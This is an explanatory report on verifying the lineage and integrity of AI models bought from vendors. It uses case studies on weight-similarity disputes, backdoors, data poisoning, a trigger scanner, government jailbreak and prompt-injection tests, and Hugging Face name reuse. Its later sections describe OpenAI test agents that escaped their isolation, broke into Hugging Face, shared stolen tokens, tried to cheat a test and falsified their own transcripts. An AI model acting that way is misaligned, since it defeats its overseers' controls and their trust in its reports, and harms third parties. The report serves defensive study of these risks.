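Entrants in the South Korean government's competition to develop a national AI model have to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals that pass between parts of a model.

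The comparison used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same general direction. LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive and of similar size, so almost any two lists of them do. Take the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9):

(0.9 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9² + 1.0² + 1.1²) = 2.98 ÷ 3.02 ≈ 0.987

The cosine similarity is almost 99 per cent, although one list rises where the other falls. Subtracting the average, 1.0, from each number before comparing the lists gives the ordinary correlation, which is −1.

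Upstage replied on 2 January with a briefing, also streamed online, for about 70 people from industry and government. According to Digital Today, it presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It said the disputed weights made up about 0.0004 per cent of the model. It also said that Solar's tokenizer shares about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries, or 41 per cent, with the other model's, whereas related tokenizers usually share more than 70 per cent.

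The logs and checkpoints are the strongest of this evidence. If outsiders can examine the early checkpoints, they can see whether training began from random weights or from a model that already worked. The tokenizer comparison is weaker, because someone who copied a model's weights could still replace its tokenizer.

Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further. His company then published Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which subtracts the averages and adds the controls that the original lacked:

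| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Microsoft's Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The unrelated pair had a higher cosine similarity than the disputed one. Sionic AI concluded that the original evidence did not support derivation, but also that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model was derived from another. Upstage stayed in the competition and was among the last three teams in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

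A single comparison with an unrelated model would have exposed the flaw before Ko published. If somebody gives Tarn a similarity score, it should ask for scores calculated the same way for several unrelated pairs and at least one known derivative.

### Why a clean file can contain a backdoor

Even if these tests confirm that Tarn's model descends from Calder-30B through Calder-30B-Claims, Tarn still doesn't know whether fen-tunes trained it to recommend payment when an invoice contains a certain phrase. A file scan looks for malicious code, so it would miss this backdoor, which contains none. The model would have learned the response the same way it learned to summarise letters, through small changes spread across a great many weights, and nobody can yet read a model's full behaviour from its weights.

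Testers can't try every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. A trigger can also be longer than three tokens, or it can be a topic or a date.

Running old claims through the model helps less than it seems to, because it measures only how often the fault occurs in ordinary work. If 3,000 randomly chosen claims all produce sensible proposals, Tarn can be about 95 per cent confident that the model mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 claims of that kind. But a fraudster who knows the phrase can put it on every invoice, and so choose when the fault occurs.

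Someone other than a model's publisher can plant a backdoor in it. Laboratories collect much of their training text from the web, where an outsider can leave documents designed to create a backdoor, a practice called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many such documents an attacker would need. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data to teach the models a harmless test behaviour, producing gibberish after a particular phrase.

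In these experiments, larger models were almost no harder to poison. A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. These results contradict the assumption, often made before, that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

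The study trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. A subtle one, such as favouring certain invoices, might take more documents. Calder-30B is also larger than any model in the study, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past the laboratory's filters. For Tarn, the more direct risk is fen-tunes, which chose all of its own training text.

Later training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models with hidden triggers and then applied standard safety training, but the hidden behaviour often survived. Showing a model examples of its own bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests. A fine-tuner could therefore unknowingly pass on a backdoor from a base model.

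### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for backdoored models that works without being given the trigger, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored models often memorise parts of the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour, and a trigger changes their internal activity in recognisable ways. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, looks for fragments that recur, and checks which of them cause those internal changes. It then produces a short list of suspected triggers for an analyst to test.

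The researchers tested the scanner on models known to contain backdoors. When the hidden behaviour was a fixed phrase, it detected 36 of 41 models, or 88 per cent. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The second result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still have about a one-in-eighteen chance of passing all 13.

The scanner works less well when the hidden behaviour can take many forms, such as writing insecure code, because there is no single output to look for. Tarn's imagined backdoor falls somewhere between the two cases, because the recommendation is always "pay" but the wording would vary from claim to claim. The largest model the researchers tested had 14 billion weights, about half as many as Tarn's. The method also needs the model's files, so nobody can use it through an API.

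A clean result therefore lowers the risk without removing it. An alarm is more useful than a clean result because an analyst can test the suspected trigger. Clerkwell should scan both the fen-tunes model and the smallbits copy, since some attacks take effect only after quantisation.

Clerkwell can add a cheaper test. It could take a few hundred closed claims, change one detail that should not matter, such as the repair shop's name or a footnote's wording, and check whether any proposals change. It could also run the claims through Calder-30B and have a claims handler examine every case where the two models give different answers about payment. These checks might expose a crude backdoor or an accidental bias, but they would miss a trigger that nobody thought to include.

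### Government evaluations of open-weight models

Some governments test popular open-weight models themselves. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's online service.

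Evaluators tested agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) by hiding malicious instructions in the material the agents worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In another experiment, the evaluators used a common trick to get around the models' safety training. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

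The hijacking result would matter to Tarn if the assistant's lineage included that model, because claim files contain letters and invoices that outsiders wrote. But the figures come from tests of DeepSeek's original release. Fine-tuning, quantisation, and Clerkwell's own instructions and filters could raise or lower them. Such a report is a reason for Tarn to repeat the relevant test on the finished product.

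CAISI's tests are useful, but the agency is part of the US government, which wants American AI to succeed abroad, so its choice of models and comparisons deserves some scrutiny. The tests would also miss a planted trigger that no tester typed.

### What a buyer can test through an API

Tarn has no copy of the weights, so it can't compare or scan them. It can require Clerkwell or an outside laboratory to do so and to send the results. If Clerkwell gives it an API, a connection through which programs send prompts and receive answers, Tarn can run several tests itself:

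| Test | What a clear result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a candidate parent and controls | The model is unusually similar to the candidate | Can't separate copying from distillation |
| Distribution of one-token answers | The service behaves like a particular known model | Heavy further training can hide the base model |
| Number of tokens the service counts in a prompt | Two services cut up and wrap text in the same way | Unrelated models can share a tokenizer |
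| Closed claims with small changes | The product handles those claims consistently | Misses triggers that nobody included |
| The same prompts every month | Something has changed since the last run | Doesn't show what changed |

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) covers the second test. The tester collects many single-token answers and compares how often each token appears. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3 per cent of true matches and accepted 7.3 per cent of false ones. That is good enough to check one named model, but if Tarn compared the assistant with 100 unrelated models, it should expect about seven false matches.

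The same paper reports that a model that the company Writer markets as its own was as close to an open Qwen model as two services running the same model typically are to each other. It presents this as a statistical finding with possible innocent explanations. The method can also point to the wrong family. An NVIDIA model with a documented Llama base came out closer to Qwen than to Llama, apparently because NVIDIA had trained it so heavily.

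Token counts are easy to collect because many services report them for billing, but they are poor evidence of a model's ancestry. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that was perfect during development but, when applied to new pairs of models, found only half of the related pairs it could assess. Sometimes an API reveals the base model directly, as when an identifier exposed the one behind the coding tool Cursor.

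Tarn should ask for an endpoint, an address for sending prompts, that bypasses Clerkwell's instructions and document search, because these would shape the answers and make the comparison with Calder-30B unfair. The agreement test is then affordable, since sending 1,000 prompts to one suspect, one candidate and ten controls requires 12,000 very short answers. Clerkwell could connect the test endpoint to a different model from the one that handles claims, so Tarn should also send some prompts through the ordinary product and compare the replies.

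For the monthly test, Tarn saves the product's replies to a few hundred fixed prompts on the day it approves the product, then sends the same prompts each month and compares the replies. It turns randomness off if the API allows it, and repeats the prompts several times in the first week to learn how much the replies normally vary. The test needs no control models or theory about the model's ancestry. If 98 per cent of replies usually match the saved ones and only 80 per cent match in September, something has changed. It could be the model, its precision, Clerkwell's instructions or Oxbow's software, and Tarn can ask Clerkwell which.

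## Three incidents, and which evidence would have caught them

Three public incidents show how these kinds of evidence work. In 2025, security researchers took over abandoned account names on Hugging Face that large cloud services still relied on. In March 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor released a model without naming the Chinese model it was based on. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. None of these incidents involved an insurer, but Tarn Mutual could face each problem in its own supply chain.

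### Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2 is a model that writes software. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) covered the launch on 19 March and described Composer 2 as Cursor's own model. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its input price was a tenth of Opus 4.6's. Cursor did not name a base model in its announcement.

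Two days later, The Decoder reported that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer had noticed a model identifier containing the name Kimi, and The Decoder also credited Kimi employees who had examined the model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base of the next model.

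Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining (the long first stage of training) came from the base and that Cursor did the rest. If he meant computing power, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold at which EU guidelines treat whoever modifies a model as its provider. Customers couldn't check the figure, and it doesn't show how much of the model's ability or behaviour came from Kimi.

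Kimi K2.5's public licence allows commercial use. However, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. The Decoder puts Cursor's business customers at around 50,000, so an average of $400 a month from each would have reached the revenue limit:

50,000 × $400 = $20 million

A separate agreement can replace such a clause. Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, its inference host, and Moonshot said the use was authorised. Moonshot therefore had no complaint about its rights, but Cursor's customers could not learn from that permission what they were using.

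Fireworks had much the same role for Cursor as Oxbow Compute had for Tarn, so an accurate list of Cursor's subcontractors could have included Fireworks and left out Moonshot.

Cursor also added Composer 2 to a product that many companies had already approved. A company that had reviewed Cursor when it offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to review it again unless its contract required notice of new models. SpaceX also bought Cursor and had renamed the product Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com.

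### Whether origin matters when the host is American

Some people would say that the origin of Composer 2 hardly matters if an American company runs it on American servers, because a customer's code goes to Cursor and the host, not to Moonshot. Cursor had also trained the model so much further that its test results differed from Kimi's, so customers could reasonably judge the finished product on its own performance. The Decoder sees nothing wrong with the common practice of building on an open model, and objects only to selling it under another brand without saying so.

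The opposing argument is that the servers' location determines where the data goes but not what the model writes. Customers put a coding model's output into their own software. If somebody had trained the base model to write insecure code in certain circumstances, that code would end up on the customers' machines wherever the model ran. *Sleeper Agents* showed that later training doesn't reliably remove such behaviour. Some customers also have to follow rules about who developed a model, and those rules may apply wherever the servers are.

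Nobody has shown that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, and the added risk was probably small for most private customers. But a defence contractor and a games studio could reasonably have reached different decisions about it. Until 21 March, customers who relied on Cursor's announcement didn't know there was anything to decide. Tarn would be in the same position if Clerkwell called its assistant's model "our own", which would sound reasonable if Clerkwell had done some training itself.

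### Abandoned names on Hugging Face

Software usually requests a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name, such as "smallbits/Calder-30B-Claims". In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that after an account is deleted, someone else can register its name and publish a different model at the old address. Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

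If the owner deletes the account, requests for its models fail, and somebody will probably notice. The problem is harder to see if the owner first moves the models to another account, perhaps because one company has bought another. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If the owner later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

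Suppose smallbits joins a company, moves its models to the company's account and deletes its old account. Oxbow's software keeps requesting the old name and gets the right file for months. Then a stranger registers "smallbits", and the next time Oxbow's server restarts, it loads the stranger's file. Clerkwell's questionnaire answer and bill of materials still show the correct account and model names, although a different person now controls the account.

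Saraf and Balassiano found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that companies use to build and run AI products. They also found some on Kaggle (Google's hub) and in thousands of open-source projects, including several well-known ones. To test the danger, they registered one abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a harmless-looking model containing their own code. In both cases, the code ran on the machine that served the model. Google's machine was in a restricted environment, but at Microsoft the researchers obtained the permissions of the customer's service, which gave them a foothold in the customer's account. They removed the code afterwards.

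A vendor that used one of these catalogues might never have dealt with Hugging Face directly. It might also have trusted the green check mark that Google put next to models it had verified would run on Vertex AI. Some of these models no longer had an owner on the hub. A buyer who received a screenshot of the mark could easily have mistaken it for a check on the publisher.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now searches its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This better protects Vertex AI users, although a name could change hands between daily searches. It does not protect software that fetches a model directly from Hugging Face.

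Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but their report describes no specific change by either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed for anyone who requests models by name alone. Buyers should assume it still does. A fixed revision or a private copy of the model protects against it.

The researchers also recommend searching a product's code for every model name, because they found reusable names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation. Even if Clerkwell has fixed the revision of its main model, a test script or a setting for when that model is unavailable might request another model by name. Tarn can ask for the results of such a search.

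The incident was a demonstration, and the report identifies no real victims. The report gives the number of abandoned names in each of the two cloud catalogues only as "several". Palo Alto Networks sells security reviews, so it benefits if companies worry about this. But the two successful tests are hard to dismiss, since the companies running those services have far larger security teams than Clerkwell's.

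### What OpenAI's agents reached in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but found ways around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

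Hugging Face believes that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test and were not trying to change other people's models. A criminal with the same access might have tried to change those models.

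The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's review, summarises Hugging Face's own findings. Together they give this picture:

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did there |
|---|---|
| Machines that process datasets | Ran their own commands on 41 of them |
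| Customer content | Opened five datasets that appear to be connected with the test |
| An internal database | Read from it; Hugging Face found no bulk copying and no changes |
| Private source code | Downloaded four repositories and changed one on a separate branch |
| Stored passwords and keys | Opened one store containing 136 keys; controls blocked 84 other operations |
| Public models | Hugging Face found no sign of changes |

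The agents also had write access to some of Hugging Face's source code, so reports that mention only the five datasets understate the intrusion. OpenAI says the change on the separate branch never reached a release, because someone closed the request to merge it and deleted the branch.

OpenAI's report also shows that a publisher's carelessness can undo the hub's own security, which matters to anyone who relies on a small publisher. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens, which are passwords for programs, in a public dataset. It confirmed that the tokens gave write access to the hub, and it shared them with other agents. If one had belonged to smallbits, anyone holding it could have replaced the claims model without breaking into Hugging Face, and the hub would have recorded the change as an ordinary update by smallbits. The report doesn't say that any agent did this.

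### How Hugging Face checked for altered models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. It reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub). It described the company's own published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of programs) more strongly, as "verified clean".

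The difference in wording probably reflects different checks. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that the packages and images matched their expected hashes. Hugging Face also reviewed its source code for unauthorised changes. The summary mentions no similar comparison for the more than three million model repositories. The finding about models therefore seems to rest on the hub's records showing no sign of tampering, which is weaker evidence than a match against known hashes.

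It is still decent evidence, because Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and altering a popular model would probably have left traces among them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, which says that apart from the five datasets, "no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". But the investigators could count only the actions they recovered. noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found just a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding.

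noze says that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches, but OpenAI describes a change on a branch of a private repository. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped in its software. If so, both companies' accounts can be true. A buyer who relied on noze's sentence to learn whether the agents had ever changed any code would have got the wrong answer.

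Outside specialists helped Hugging Face investigate, but the company published the findings itself. When noze wrote its summary, no independent forensic report had confirmed them. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues doesn't provide that confirmation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to study how the agents reasoned, cooperated and hid what they were doing.

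Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. Although the falsification was small in scale, it is a reason for caution about any investigation that relies on an agent's own record of its work.

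### What users learned, and when

Hugging Face's notice advised users to replace their access tokens and look through recent activity on their accounts. It promised to contact affected customers and partners directly. It gave no advice on checking models that users had already downloaded. More information came out over the following weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What a buyer could learn from public sources |
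|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents were inside Hugging Face |
| 16 July | An intrusion had taken place; Hugging Face saw no sign of altered public models and was still assessing customer data |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were involved |
| 27 July | A detailed timeline, including the five customer datasets |
| 30 July | A correction about which outside organisations had been involved |
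| 26 August | The findings of Wijk and colleagues |

Disclosure within three days is quick, and Hugging Face was right to say which questions were still open. But Tarn would have received no message, because it has no account on the hub and Hugging Face doesn't know that a file from smallbits handles its claims. Hugging Face could have contacted Clerkwell or Oxbow if they had accounts, but neither would have counted as affected, since the agents hadn't touched their data. One reader asked under the notice whether there was a feed for future security incidents.

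Tarn can therefore make Clerkwell responsible for watching the hub's announcements. After an incident like this, Clerkwell should report within a few days whether it or Oxbow downloaded any files during the intrusion. If Oxbow fetched the claims model in May and the hash hasn't changed, an intrusion in July can't have altered Oxbow's copy through the hub. If Oxbow fetched the model on 12 July, Clerkwell needs a hash recorded before the 11th. Clerkwell should also confirm that it has replaced its tokens, as Hugging Face advised.

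### The hub as a supplier

No questionnaire from Tarn would have predicted the intrusion. noze blames much of the damage on ordinary configuration mistakes, including an internal account with far more access than it should have. Outsiders can't see such mistakes, and Hugging Face itself apparently hadn't noticed this one, so it could have answered a question about access controls honestly and still been wrong. An auditor with access to the systems might have found the mistake, but Tarn has no right to send one.

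Much of the evidence about the models on the hub also comes from the hub itself. The lineage tag, the file history, the scanner's "safe" label and the hash on the download page all come from Hugging Face's systems. An intruder with enough control could change a file and several of these records at once, so Tarn should not count them as four separate confirmations.

NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). NVIDIA promises to keep the hub open to every model builder and not to require its own chips.

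The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and a way to hurt its rivals. Stan attributes this to a Reuters report from 28 October, which cites two unnamed people. The department declined to comment. An inquiry doesn't mean the department will try to block the deal, but for now a vendor should say that NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, not that it owns it.

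The purchase wouldn't alter any file that Oxbow already has. It could eventually affect prices, terms of service, or which models the hub promotes, and NVIDIA's promise is not a contract with Tarn. It might also improve the hub's security, since NVIDIA has far more money to spend on it.

Dependence on one company is a more immediate issue. If Oxbow uses NVIDIA's chips and Clerkwell later switches to a model that NVIDIA published, after the purchase the chips, the model and the hub would all come from NVIDIA. American guidance advises banks to look for this kind of concentration. A buyer that lists only direct suppliers and their subcontractors would probably miss it.

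### What each kind of evidence would have shown

Some evidence would have helped before these incidents, and some only afterwards. For the third incident, the table covers a hypothetical case in which the intruders altered a model, though Hugging Face says they didn't.

| Evidence | Unnamed base model | Reassigned name | Model altered at the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | A direct question about lineage would have required Cursor to name Kimi or give a false answer | The line of configuration shows whether the software requests a bare name | No warning; afterwards, the download date shows who is at risk |
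| Bill of materials | Names Kimi if the vendor fills in the ancestors | Looks correct unless someone compares the hash | Helps find affected products afterwards |
| File scan | Nothing, since an honest file can have an undisclosed parent | May catch hostile code, but not altered weights | The same |
| Hash or signature | Nothing about the parent unless a signed build record names it | Stops the replacement if the server checks it | Reveals a change made after someone recorded the hash |
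| Tests on the model | May show an unusual similarity to Kimi | May show that the answers have changed | May show that the answers have changed |
| Incident reports | Nothing until two days after launch | A general warning from September 2025 | Nothing until 16 July |

For Composer 2, the easiest useful evidence to get was a written answer to the question "Which model was each one made from?" Cursor could have lied, but a false written answer is much harder to excuse than a blog post that leaves something out. A lineage test might also have exposed the connection, but only if the customer had thought to include Kimi among the candidates. Outsiders identified the base model within two days, faster than almost any buyer's review. A customer who learned of it from the news could still have asked for an explanation under a contract term requiring notice of new models.

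For reassigned names, the best evidence is also the easiest to collect. One line of configuration shows whether Oxbow requests a fixed revision, and Tarn can ask for that line before signing. A vendor could truthfully answer every question about the model's original publisher and still be exposed, because the answers would describe the name's previous owner.

Tarn had no way to prevent an alteration at the hub. A hash recorded before the alteration could have revealed it, but a vendor that first downloaded the model during the intrusion would have recorded the altered file's hash, and every later check would have passed.

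A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate from the vendor would have made no difference in any of these cases, because neither involves examining the model itself.

### How often such things happen

Tarn can't use these cases to estimate how likely its own supplier is to have the same problem, because they became public for reasons that don't apply to most products. The Decoder reports that Cursor has more than one million daily users, many of them programmers, and employees of the base model's maker had a motive to investigate. Clerkwell might have 40 customers, none of whom would look for an identifier in its traffic. If fen-tunes noticed that a claims assistant sounded like its model, it might be pleased and not tell anyone.

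Any estimate of the number of hidden cases depends almost entirely on the share that outsiders discover. One known case suggests about two undisclosed base models in total if outsiders find half of them, and about 200 if they find one in 200. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, so a vendor can't use the small number of scandals to argue that undisclosed models are rare, and a consultant can't use Cursor to argue that they are everywhere.

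The reassigned names are harder still to count. Saraf and Balassiano looked for names that a stranger could take. They did not look for names that had already been taken and misused. A company that loaded a replacement model through a broken redirect would have seen no error, and if the replacement gave sensible answers, the company might have had no reason to investigate.

In May 2026, agents in a separate OpenAI training run used publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a small application on the hub. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. Outsiders learned about it months later, and only because the much larger July incident led OpenAI to publish its report. Similar activity by a company that never had a large incident might still be unknown.

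The July intrusion was also unusual. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that one test of highly capable models with reduced safeguards can't show how often agents will do this. The agents left recoverable traces of thousands of actions. Someone who used one publisher's stolen token to change one file would have left far fewer, so the intrusions investigators can describe in detail may differ from the ones they miss.

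Better figures would have to come from products that nobody had reason to suspect. Researchers could pick 100 AI products at random, get permission to test them, and compare each vendor's stated base model with the results. If the test never missed and they found no undisclosed base, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of such products had one:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With a test that finds 86 per cent of true parents, the limit rises to about 3.4 per cent, and it would be higher still if the researchers left likely parents off their list of candidates. A large buyer could run a smaller version of the study with its own vendors. Tarn has 60 vendors that use AI, and its contracts could give it the right to test a few of them each year, chosen at random.
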